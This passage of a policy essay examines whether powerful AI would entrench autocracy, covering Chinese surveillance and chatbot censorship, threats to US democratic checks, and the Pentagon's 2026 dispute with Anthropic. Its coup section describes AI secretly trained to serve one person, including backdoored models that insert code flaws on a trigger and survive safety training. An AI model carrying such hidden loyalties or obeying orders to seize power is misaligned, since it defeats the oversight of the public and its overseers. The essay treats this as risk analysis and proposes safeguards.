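The consequences depend on how easily the ruler can send in his security forces. In a mildly repressive country, opponents see that his support is probably real and don't challenge him. In a moderately repressive country, the ruler may trust the crowd's support and keep his forces at home while his opponents gamble that it is faked, and sometimes, as in Romania, they are right. In a very repressive country, the forces are already in place and easy to use, so he uses them every time and survives, despite knowing very little about his people. Drones and automated police would make force even easier to use, so they could end the ruler's fear of his people while leaving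 him just as ignorant about them.

That ignorance can kill millions of people, as it did in the Great Leap Forward. In 1958 Mao Zedong's government moved hundreds of millions of peasants into communes, promising that abundance would soon follow. Local officials competed to report record harvests. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for that year, when the real figure was about 200 million. It relied on such figures when it took grain from the villages, and it exported more than four million tonnes in 1959 while peasants starved. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy that summer, Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against "rightists", which made it even more dangerous to report the truth. Most estimates of the death toll are between 15 and 45 million.

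China had enough food to prevent most of these deaths. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared (2015) found that rural death rates were higher in regions that produced more food per person. They argue that this happened because the state set each region's quota mostly from its past harvests and couldn't adjust quickly when output fell, so it took far too much from the most productive places.

The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever suffered a major famine. Newspapers report hunger early, and a government that must face voters has strong reasons to act on the reports. India had famines under British rule but has had none on that scale since independence. Mao's government had neither a free press nor voters to face when the Great Leap Forward led to famine. The Great Leap Forward is a clear case of incentives defeating a stated goal, because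 Mao may well have wanted abundance, but every official below him had a reason to tell him he had already achieved it.

Over time, repression can also worsen the advice that rulers receive. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin describe how a ruler who represses people reduces the immediate threat to himself but has more to lose if he falls. He therefore chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones, and is more likely to make a disastrous decision.

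### Whether AI would tell a ruler the truth

AI might have helped Mao get accurate grain figures. Software can estimate a harvest from satellite images, without relying on officials who might misreport it to protect their careers. Molly Roberts, a scholar of Chinese censorship whom Truex interviewed for *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, thinks AI could make governments less dependent on human informants, whose interests may differ from the government's. This would be an improvement for matters that sensors can measure.

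Finding out what people think is harder. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argued in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI may strengthen an autocratic government's mistaken beliefs. A system that learns from what frightened people post and what ambitious officials report will learn their falsehoods. The government then acts on the system's conclusions, and the results become data for the next version. Democracies have this problem too, but their critics can point out the error in public. Farrell (2023) admitted in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that these claims were plausible but untested.

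Eddie Yang, a political scientist, tested a similar idea. According to Farrell, Yang scored ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, using a real Chinese company's model for detecting politically sensitive content. Self-censorship had removed much of what such a model needs to learn from. Adding more of the same data hardly helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved the model's accuracy significantly. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that Chinese users keep inventing puns and euphemisms to get past the censors.

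These findings probably apply better to the narrow systems Yang studied than to transformative AI. A general model trained on much of the world's writing can already recognize dissent, and it may be able to interpret a new pun from context. It could also learn from private conversations, where people are more honest. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries that powerful AI could read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never said so openly. But once people knew about this, many would start pretending in private too.

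Because real threats are rare, even an accurate surveillance system can flag mostly innocent people. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) gives the example of a system that scans a million people for ten real threats. If it is 99% accurate, it will catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in 1,000 of the people it flags will be a real threat. The government can make the system less sensitive, but then it will miss more of its opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that a perfect police state is mathematically impossible and that better AI won't change this.

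A perfect one may be, but their arithmetic doesn't rule out one that is good enough. Better AI could lower the error rate, and with it the number of false alarms. A second check that was just as accurate and made its mistakes independently would reduce the number of innocent people flagged from 10,000 to 100, and a third would reduce it to about one. Real checks would do worse because they would share some of their mistakes. Still, false alarms are a problem today mainly because human analysts have to investigate them, and AI could do much of that work. The anger of people who are wrongly punished harms the government only if they can act on it.

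The net effect is hard to predict. Jennifer Pan, another China scholar in Truex's interview, said it was unknown whether AI would make it easier for governments to sort through information, since AI also produces so much more of it. A ruler could also ask an uncensored model for an honest opinion, but he might not want one. Mao purged his defense minister, Peng Dehuai, in 1959 for criticizing the Great Leap Forward.

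### Soldiers and police

Ceauşescu fell because the Romanian army changed sides, not just because he was ignorant. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the AI competition with China, argues that the need for human enforcers has always limited authoritarian rule and that powerful AI may remove this limit. Amodei reasons in his own essay that people are often unwilling to be as cruel as their rulers would like, while AI systems might follow any order. He adds that the same tools could let a few people bypass democratic safeguards.

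Anthropic also supports tighter controls on the chips its Chinese competitors can buy, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. But the argument has some historical support. In October 1989, some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. East German security forces had prepared to stop them but let them pass, and the government lost power within weeks.

Conscience among soldiers and police has sometimes saved lives, but many governments have found enough people who would obey. Stalin always had enough people willing to carry out the Great Terror. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the Chinese army's best units, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, other commanders obeyed, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

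Rulers have more to fear from their enforcers' ambition. By Svolik's count, insiders overthrow dictators far more often than crowds do, so a ruler has to keep paying and consulting insiders. An AI army would shrink what selectorate theory calls the winning coalition, the group whose support a ruler needs to stay in power. At first, people would still have to run the data centres, chip factories and power stations, and they might gain the kind of leverage over the ruler that generals have now. But if AI systems could eventually do that work too, a ruler who kept control of them might need almost nobody's support.

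### Workers and taxpayers

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument about workers. Governments build schools and roads partly because educated, productive people pay more tax. Companies pay their staff well because they need them and might lose them to a competitor. If AI can do nearly every job better and more cheaply, neither kind of spending earns a return. People then have no wages to tax and no labour to withdraw, and the state gets its money from companies that own AI.

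China's taxes on sales and company profits depend on people who work and spend their wages, as does its personal income tax, which brings in less than a tenth of its tax revenue. But if machines made most things and the state and large companies bought most of them, the government could be very rich while most people earned nothing.

Drago and Laine take the "curse" in their title from oil states. They argue that governments that can get their money from oil have less reason to invest in their people. In Equatorial Guinea, their example, the president's small circle controls the oil money and most people live in extreme poverty. They expect AI to have a stronger effect, because an oil state still needs people to run its economy and army, and has a reason to develop other industries since its oil will one day run out.

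Oil states differ enormously, however. Norway has saved more than $300,000 per citizen from its oil, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. Oman is a closer comparison to Equatorial Guinea because both are autocracies, and their incomes per person from natural resources were similar from 1995 to 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to nine in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell only from 263 to 109, according to the figures Drago and Laine quote.

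Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who made this comparison, think the difference arose because rulers who face a serious threat of revolt have a reason to buy the public's support with welfare. Oman's sultan was fighting a rebellion when he took power. If they are right, Oman is poor evidence that secure rulers are generous. Drago and Laine argue that AI surveillance and drones would remove the threat of revolt, and therefore the reason for generosity.

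The analogy with oil has weaknesses too. Researchers disagree about how much harm oil does to politics. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian, while Michael Ross (2012) found that oil has helped autocrats stay in power since about 1980. AI could also serve the public more directly than oil does. An oil-rich ruler still has to hire doctors and buy medicine, but AI could do much of a doctor's work itself, so a ruler with the same goodwill could help people much more.

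### How autocracies have performed

If accountability matters as much as these theories suggest, democracies should do better on average. Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson (2019) tested this with data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Countries often become democratic during an economic slump, which makes a simple before-and-after comparison misleading, so the researchers adjusted for each country's earlier income trend and its lasting differences from other countries. They found that becoming a democracy raised income per person by about 20% over the next 25 years. Democracies also invested more and did better on schooling and health.

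A 20% gain over 25 years adds less than one percentage point to annual growth. That is worth having, but since 1978 China has outgrown most democracies by a much larger margin.

The real difference may be larger than official figures suggest, because autocracies exaggerate their growth. Luis Martínez (2022) compared reported GDP with the brightness of night-time lights in satellite images of about 180 countries. The same increase in light went with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies. He estimated that autocracies overstate their annual growth by as much as 35%, so a government reporting 7% might have achieved about 5.2%. This is an average and doesn't establish that China's figures are wrong by that amount, but it suggests that the exaggeration by Mao's officials was an extreme case of a common practice.

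The differences among autocracies may matter more here than their average. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accidents. Such deaths come at more or less random times, so a change in growth afterwards probably reflects the change of leader. Growth often changed sharply after autocrats died, for better or worse, but hardly changed after democratic leaders died. Across all the leaders, a one standard deviation improvement in leader quality raised growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Mao was one of these leaders, and China's growth accelerated under his successors.

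This makes it risky to give an autocrat a decisive strategic advantage, even if the average autocrat is tolerable. The world would be ruled by one leader or a short series of them, with nothing to offset a bad one. A country ruled by a Mao can recover after his death, with help and ideas from places he never ruled.

### When serving the public costs almost nothing

Some autocracies have served their people very well. Singapore became one of the richest and healthiest countries in the world under a single party that restricted its opponents, and South Korea industrialised under a military ruler. Democracies have also tolerated terrible poverty. In India, elections and newspapers were good at preventing sudden disasters such as famine but much less effective at ending chronic deprivation. Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen calculated in 1989 that India would have had about 3.9 million fewer deaths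 a year if its death rate had been as low as China's. They estimated that this deprivation killed more people every eight years or so than China's great famine had.

These cases show that people can prosper under a small winning coalition. But Singapore and South Korea had almost no natural resources, faced dangerous neighbours, and could grow rich only by making their people productive. Their rulers therefore needed the public, which makes these cases weak evidence of how rulers would act if they didn't.

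It is also unclear how well evidence from poor countries applies to a very rich world. Every ruler in these studies had to give up something important to help the public. Rulers would no longer have to if the abundance argument is right about how cheap AI would make a good life.

Enough abundance could nearly eliminate the pressure on a ruler to neglect the public. If the ruler's budget in the earlier example grew 1,000 times larger, to $100 trillion, he could spend 1% of it on public goods and give every resident benefits worth $30,000. Each of his 1,000 supporters would still receive $99 billion instead of $100 billion. A rival could offer them the other $1 billion, but few people would risk their lives for it.

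The pressure to help the public would also disappear. In selectorate theory, the leader keeps whatever he doesn't have to spend on staying in power. AI would increase this remainder by enlarging the economy and reducing the number of people he has to pay. With only a few people to satisfy, he could spend nearly everything as he pleased, but the theory doesn't predict what he would spend it on.

Wintrobe's work suggests that much would then depend on the ruler's character. *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian* (Wintrobe, 1990) distinguishes a "tin-pot" dictator, who wants to enjoy his palaces and stay in power as cheaply as possible, from a totalitarian one, who wants as much power over the population as he can get. When the economy declines, the tin-pot represses people more to make up for lost support, while the totalitarian represses them less because he can no longer afford as much control.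 By the same reasoning, great wealth should lead the tin-pot to repress people less and the totalitarian to repress them more. Wintrobe's later book added two other types, which Times Higher Education's *Purge to succeed* (1999) lists as the tyrant and the "idealised timocrat". The timocrat is a dictator who wants his people to do well.

The hopeful argument and the argument from incentives can therefore share the premise that AI would remove most of a ruler's need to serve the public and most of the cost of serving it. They differ on what a ruler would want once neither mattered. The history of autocracy provides little evidence about this, because even the most powerful dictators needed soldiers and workers. That need led some quite selfish rulers to build schools and hospitals, which a ruler without it would build only if he wanted to.

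## How the Chinese state uses AI on its own population

History provides little evidence about how an autocrat would behave if he no longer needed soldiers or workers. China's present use of AI is evidence only of how the party behaves when technology makes it cheaper to watch and manage people. Local governments have used AI to pick out Muslims for detention in Xinjiang and to respond to protests elsewhere, and national regulators require chatbots to avoid forbidden subjects. The government has also stopped companies from using AI against consumers and workers in ways that American federal law still allows.

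### Xinjiang's policing platform

The most severe case is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a policing system in Xinjiang, home to 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Officials use the system through a phone app. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) draws on about a year spent reverse engineering that app.

The platform collects data on everyone. Some comes from cameras, checkpoints and phones, and officials gather the rest by visiting homes and filling in forms, which ask for details such as a person's height, blood type and car colour. The software flags behaviour that the authorities consider suspicious, such as using an unusual amount of electricity or a phone registered to somebody else. The app's list of suspicious software has 51 entries, including WhatsApp and tools for getting around internet censorship. The app then sends an official to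 investigate. The official questions the person, may search their phone, and reports back through the app. Human Rights Watch found that the authorities then send some of these people to political education camps.

In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a leaked police bulletin covering one week in June 2017, when Xinjiang's policing platform listed 24,412 suspicious people in the south of the region. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and detained another 706 as criminal suspects, so about two-thirds of the people listed lost their freedom. A second leak named more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. Only about a tenth of the entries mentioned terrorism or extremism. Others were detained for reasons such as studying the Quran or repeatedly switching off their phones.

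Rules like the one about electricity hardly require AI, and they are terrible at identifying terrorists. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that even an accurate system flags mostly innocent people. That applies here too, but it didn't prevent detentions, because the authorities were willing to detain people on very weak grounds. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), reports that early versions of the platform wrongly classified some people as high-risk because of glitches. The police had orders to follow the platform without question.

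### Whether surveillance prevents protest

Xinjiang could be an exception, since the party treats few other places so harshly. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether local governments across China buy AI to control unrest, whether it works, and how the purchases affect the companies that make it.

"AI-tocracy" (2023) combines 9,267 reports of protests, public demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. In 28,023 of those contracts, police or other security agencies bought something from a facial-recognition company. The paper compares each prefecture with itself over time, after subtracting changes that affected all of China. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), security agencies' purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard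 deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had barely increased before the unrest, which suggests officials were reacting to it.

But a booming city might have both more protests and more money for technology, so the researchers used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. A thunderstorm can keep protesters at home, but it gives the police no obvious reason to buy facial recognition. An algorithm chose the combinations from 18 weather measurements that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. They then measured how purchases responded to the part of the unrest that these combinations predicted. The effect was 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, larger than the earlier estimate, and it stayed about the same when they adjusted for local income and government revenue.

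It was harder to tell whether the technology prevented unrest, because police buy the most AI where they have had the most trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make it look as if facial recognition causes protests. The researchers instead compared how much unrest increased in different prefectures when the weather favoured it. The increase was about a quarter smaller in prefectures whose security agencies had one standard deviation more AI, and at least half smaller where those agencies had also bought more high-resolution cameras. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other non-security bodies made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments.

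Facial recognition probably reduced unrest, but the quarter is a rough estimate of how much. Its statistical significance is borderline in two of the four versions of the analysis. Unlike the weather, the stock of AI was not random, so places that bought more AI may also have had other ways of preventing unrest.

The purchases also helped the companies. After winning its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%. About half of the additional products were for commercial customers. One likely reason is that the contracts give companies data on many faces, and they can use what they learn from it in their other products. A police department in Heilongjiang, for instance, ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. Companies with these contracts were also three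 to four percentage points more likely to begin exporting than companies that won non-security contracts in prefectures with similar unrest.

Beraja and colleagues therefore describe a cycle in which unrest leads the police to buy AI, the AI helps to suppress unrest, and the purchases pay for better AI. This is evidence against the view that repression will hold back Chinese technology. Yang had found that self-censorship deprives political AI of useful data, but this should affect facial recognition less, because people can hide their opinions much more easily than their faces. Similar cycles have occurred in democracies, as when American military research led to the internet. The economists don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, and they couldn't tell whether the boom in facial recognition drew talent away from other fields.

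Their data end before the largest recent test of this surveillance, the protests of November 2022. People in many Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns, some holding up blank sheets of paper. According to Ryan and colleagues, police used surveillance technology to track down protesters, even some who had covered their faces, and warned them at home never to protest again. But surveillance hadn't prevented the protests, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. It had other reasons too, including that the virus was already getting out of control. Still, the protests suggest that crowds could put pressure on the party even after a decade of heavy investment in cameras.

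### Police, courts and prisons

More recent systems try to combine data from different agencies. Pudong, a district of Shanghai, has a "City Brain" that reportedly drew on at least 290,000 cameras by 2021. It helps the district deal with illegal parking and rubbish as well as crime. In 2023 one town in Pudong ordered an AI system that would also raise an alarm when it detected a crowd gathering, though the purchasing document didn't specify what sort of crowd should trigger the alarm.

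Police, prosecutors and judges in Shanghai share a program called the 206 System for criminal cases. It checks evidence and estimates how dangerous a suspect is, which can affect whether he is jailed before trial. Two academics with inside access found that it used more than 50 variables, including the suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Defendants learned what it recommended but little about how it worked. Shanghai's prosecutors also have a newer model that recommends whether to prosecute and what sentence to seek. Its recommendations are officially only advice, but a prosecutor who wants to be more lenient has to explain why and submit a form for approval, which gives busy prosecutors a reason to agree with the model.

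Defendants in China had little protection even before AI. The country prosecutes well over a million people a year, and its courts acquitted just 418 in 2024. Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI increases the justice system's existing dangers but doesn't add new kinds. The same software might do more damage in a fairer system, because defendants there would have more protections to lose.

Some of these systems probably work less well than officials claim. Local governments want to seem modern, vendors want to sell software, and ASPI's researchers did not check every claim. One prison in Guangzhou says its cameras can detect at roll call which inmates are angry, although psychologists have found that faces are an unreliable guide to emotion. Foreign journalists also exaggerated China's social credit system, which many described as an AI-generated score for every citizen. It has mostly been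 a collection of separate blacklists, many of them for people and companies that ignore court judgments. But a system that makes many mistakes can still do great harm if officials have to act on its results, as Xinjiang's platform showed.

### Censorship inside language models

Chinese chatbots have to pass a political test before release. Under a national standard from 2025, a model must refuse at least 95% of questions on forbidden topics and no more than 5% of questions on acceptable ones. The second limit exists because the government also wants useful products. The standard lists 31 kinds of risk, including some that would worry most governments, such as terrorism and obscenity, but also violations of "core socialist values". A set of test questions that Fudan University and a state standards institute released in 2024 puts "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" in that last category.

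Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused to answer 36% of the time and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while the American models, GPT and Llama, refused less than 3% of the time.

Ryan and colleagues ran a similar test with about 160 images on 12 sensitive subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and Uyghur protests, plus some harmless images for comparison. They asked four Chinese and two American models to describe each image and explain its significance in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and ran every test three times. They also compared the same Chinese models on different companies' servers to find out where the censorship took place.

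On Alibaba's own service, its Qwen model answered fewer than 30% of prompts with sensitive images. On an American company's servers, it answered 98% in English, 80% in Simplified Chinese (the script of mainland China) and 65% in Traditional Chinese (the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong). So most refusals came from a filter Alibaba had placed around the model, but some came from the model itself. Z.ai's GLM answered nearly everything on American servers, but on Z.ai's own service it answered nothing about Communist Party leaders or Uyghur protests. Anyone who downloads these models can avoid the filter, but most people in China use the companies' services.

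Refusal rates also miss some of the censorship. Baidu's Ernie model answered almost every prompt, but its answers could change with the language. The researchers showed it a photograph of a London protest by Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. When they asked about it in English, Ernie mentioned the group's persecution, but in Simplified Chinese it told them to "consciously resist the infiltration of cults". In CIVICUS's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), Fergus Ryan, who led the study, argues that the state uses AI in this way to distort people's sense of what is real. A slanted answer may well mislead people more than a refusal, because a refusal shows them that something is missing.

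The picture test included only about a dozen images per subject, and its DeepSeek model was so small that its failures could have come from either censorship or a lack of knowledge. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group that campaigns against dictatorships, paid for the study. American models also withheld some answers. For example, ChatGPT did not name Hu Jintao, China's former president, from his photograph, probably because of a privacy rule. But Pan and Xu found the same broad difference with another method, and the Chinese standard openly requires censorship.

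The subjects that Chinese AI services will discuss are a clue to the motive for censorship. Alibaba's service refused 15% of a set of harmless images that mostly showed protests outside China, such as Black Lives Matter marches. Both Alibaba's and Z.ai's services were much more willing to discuss the Great Leap Forward, despite the famine it caused. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013) found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors left up a lot of harsh criticism but removed posts that might bring people together to act. If censors mainly fear organised opposition, a party that nobody could overthrow might censor less, as the hopeful argument about secure rulers predicts.

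Xinjiang is evidence against that prediction. The authorities there detained people for studying the Quran at home, which is hardly a threat to the government. They did so at least partly because they wanted Uyghurs to live differently, and feeling more secure would not change that aim. ASPI also found that the state is paying for language models in Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages so that it can monitor what people say in them. Private companies had little reason to build good ones because few customers speak these languages.

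### Rules that protect users and workers

China has also regulated AI to protect ordinary people, often sooner than the United States. Its Personal Information Protection Law has limited what companies can do with people's data since 2021, while the United States still has no general federal privacy law. Rules from 2022 let users turn off personalised recommendations, forbid companies to use algorithms to overcharge certain customers, and require delivery apps to consider their drivers' rights when setting routes and pay. Since 2025, businesses that use facial recognition to identify customers have generally had to offer them another way to identify themselves.

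In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration proposed rules for AI that imitates people, such as virtual girlfriends and boyfriends. Companies would have to remind users that they were talking to a machine, suggest a break after two hours, and have a human take over if someone threatened suicide. These protections address a real danger, since lonely people can become very dependent on an AI companion, and California has a similar law. The Chinese draft also extended censorship by prohibiting content that endangers national security. Rules on these services took effect in July 2026.

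Workers have won some cases too. The same month, Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a map data collector whose employer had automated his work and dismissed him. Chinese law lets employers end a contract after a major change in circumstances that they couldn't have foreseen. The arbitrators ruled that adopting AI didn't count, because the company had chosen to do it and shouldn't make the worker bear the risk. A court in Hangzhou later sided with another worker, who lost his job after AI took over his tasks and he refused a lower-paid position. Authorities publicise such cases partly to guide later decisions. But employers can still pay dismissed workers compensation, or replace people gradually as they leave, and workers have no right to form independent unions to resist either.

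These protections show that the party does use its power to improve people's lives, but nearly all of them restrain companies. The privacy law allows cameras in public places for public security, and lets state bodies collect people's data without telling them if notifying them would interfere with the bodies' duties. Human Rights Watch argued that many of the platform's practices in Xinjiang broke existing Chinese laws, but those laws did not protect the people in the camps. A more powerful AI might therefore give Chinese people excellent protection from fraud, addiction and bad employers but no protection from the state.

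### What people think of it

Some Chinese people may be content with how the state uses AI. Genia Kostka, Léa Steinacker and Miriam Meckel (2021) found that 67% of Chinese respondents to an online survey accepted facial recognition, compared with 48% of Americans and 38% of Germans. But Xu Xu, Genia Kostka and Xun Cao (2022) found that Chinese students supported the social credit system less after learning that the government could use it for repression.

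Fear can also affect the answers, which is why Carter, Carter and Schick found much lower support for the party with list experiments than with direct questions. In a list experiment, a random half of the respondents see, say, three harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus a statement of support for the party. If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.4, the difference of 0.6 means that about 60% support the party. Respondents don't reveal whether they personally support it unless they agree with all of the statements or none.

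Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019) used list experiments to test four common measures of support for China's government and found that direct questions inflated all four by about 25 percentage points. List experiments have errors too. Some people lose count on the longer list, which can make support look too low, and others still give the safe answer, which makes it look too high. So the party probably has majority support, but a much smaller majority than ordinary polls suggest. The experiments by Carter, Carter and Schick also suggested that fear of repression keeps about 40% of people from joining protests against the government. Better surveillance may make even these surveys less reliable, because fewer people will believe their answers are anonymous.

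### What would change with far more powerful AI

Repression still requires many people, which is one limit on it today. From the summer of 2016 to the summer of 2017, Xinjiang advertised roughly 100,000 security jobs for a population of about 25 million. Recruiting at that rate across China would mean about 5.6 million new posts, in a country with around two million police officers. Online censorship also needs many people. ASPI's review of more than 100 job adverts for censors found that AI now does much of the work, but companies still hire people to catch satire and coded language.

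More capable AI could do most of this surveillance work. It could watch every camera, understand jokes in Tibetan, and question people by phone. There are already small signs of this change. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought facial recognition, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. If the cost of staff is part of why the rest of China doesn't live under Xinjiang's system, far more powerful AI would weaken that restraint.

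However, it may be only a small part of the reason. The party seems to have little wish to treat most Chinese people as it treats Uyghurs, and it would risk losing the majority's support if it tried. Present evidence can't settle whether that would change, because every Chinese leader so far has needed the public to work and has had some reason to fear its anger. Whatever success the lockdown protests had was against a government in that position. Today's systems also can't show whether a superintelligent one would obey the police. But when Chinese officials faced unrest, they bought tools to suppress it, and in Xinjiang they acted on a crude system's output without much caring whether it was right.

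## Whether a Western lead would stay under democratic control

The case for a Western lead depends on the United States still being a democracy once it has transformative AI. Most of that case relies on American elections, courts and newspapers, which should prevent the government from building anything like Xinjiang's policing system. But if AI would let a Chinese ruler rule without needing soldiers and workers, it might do the same for an American president or the head of an AI company, which would leave a choice between two autocracies.

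### Why a president needs other people

The American constitution gives other people power over the president. Voters can replace him after four years. Congress controls his budget and can remove him from office, and courts can declare his orders illegal. Newspapers and whistleblowers can tell the public what he has done. But these powers work only if others cooperate. Federal judges, for example, rely on marshals to enforce their orders, and the marshals work for the Justice Department, which answers to the president. An election removes him only if officials count the votes honestly and soldiers and civil servants stop obeying him once he has lost.

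In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate burglary. The attorney general resigned rather than do it, and his deputy refused too. The next official in line fired the prosecutor. But the refusals caused so much public anger that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, and he left office within a year.

South Korea came closer to losing its democracy in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers acted slowly and reluctantly. A commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out, which the troops never did. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote down martial law, 190 to 0, and it ended after about six hours.

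A simple model shows why the number of people matters. Suppose an illegal order needs the help of n people, each of whom would refuse with probability r, whatever the others did. The chance that nobody refuses is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

If each person independently has a 5% chance of refusing an order, there is a 0.6% chance that nobody refuses when the order needs 100 people, and a 77% chance when it needs five. In reality, people watch what their colleagues do, a president can appoint loyalists first, and a single refusal may not be enough to stop an order, as Nixon's case shows. Still, an order that needs fewer people has fewer chances to fail.

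AI could replace many of the people a government relies on, including soldiers, police, intelligence analysts and the officials who process its decisions. It can't replace voters, judges or members of Congress in the same way, because their authority comes from the law. But their decisions would have little effect if the AI systems carrying them out obeyed only the president. There would also be fewer whistleblowers. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, leaked secret documents showing that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records. An AI system doing his job would probably not report such a program unless its developers had designed it to.

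### How a small group could take power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, examines how AI could help someone seize power even in an established democracy. The simplest way is for a leader to replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to him. Each step could have a good justification, since robots save soldiers' lives and software is cheaper than clerks. If designers build military AI to follow the chain of command, with the president at the top, he may end up with an army that cannot refuse his orders.

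An AI system could also look neutral while secretly serving someone. A senior engineer might train his company's best model to behave normally in every test but help him whenever it could. If that model then helped build its successors, it could pass this loyalty on to them, and all of the company's systems might serve him by the time the army and police were using them.

Researchers have already built small versions of such models. Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) then gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's inner workings or training data. Auditors therefore have a reasonable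 chance of finding a hidden objective if companies give them that access, although a more capable model might hide its aims better.

The last danger is that a few people get powerful AI long before anyone else. If AI takes over AI research, a company's internal systems could improve enormously within months. Its leaders could then set millions of copies of the AI to work on hacking, weapons design or political strategy, while Congress and the public still had only the previous generation. American companies already seem to keep their best models in-house for months.

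These dangers can combine. For example, a company head could use exclusive access to plant secret loyalties in military systems. The plotters would not need to control the whole army. Some coups have succeeded with few troops because the rest stayed in their barracks.

The history of rich democracies is somewhat reassuring. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi (1997) found that no democracy with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975 had ever fallen, and the United States is several times richer than that. But every leader in their data needed many people's help, so their finding may be weak evidence about a leader who doesn't. Competition among American companies is a better reason for hope. Several have models of similar strength, so none has had exclusive access to the best AI for long. That protection would disappear if one company pulled far ahead, or if the government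 merged their work into a single project.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards for each danger. They say developers should train AI to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks, and publish the rules it follows. They want developers to let outsiders search models for hidden loyalties, secure their systems so that even the chief executive can't alter a model in secret, and share powerful capabilities with several independent bodies. They say governments should require military AI to obey the law rather than a person, and buy it from more than one supplier.

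Many of these measures would restrain the leaders who would have to adopt them. They also require systems that sometimes refuse orders, and in 2026 the US military punished a company for selling it AI with conditions attached.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's AI, Claude, in 2024. The contract terms allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but not to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI kills without a person deciding to. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It had no technical means to enforce them and could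 not directly see what the Pentagon did with Claude.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not be enough. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, called these concerns "understandable" but said he had other suppliers who had never raised them and would never have a veto over the military.

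On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label for companies whose products might expose the military to spying or sabotage, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The court pointed out that the first threat treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential. Amodei refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

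Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases, according to Lawfare. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process, and broken the law on supply chain risks. By then the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude once the military had installed it, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other companies' models. The Pentagon had also continued negotiating for a contract with Anthropic immediately after the ban, which would be odd if it suspected the company of sabotage.

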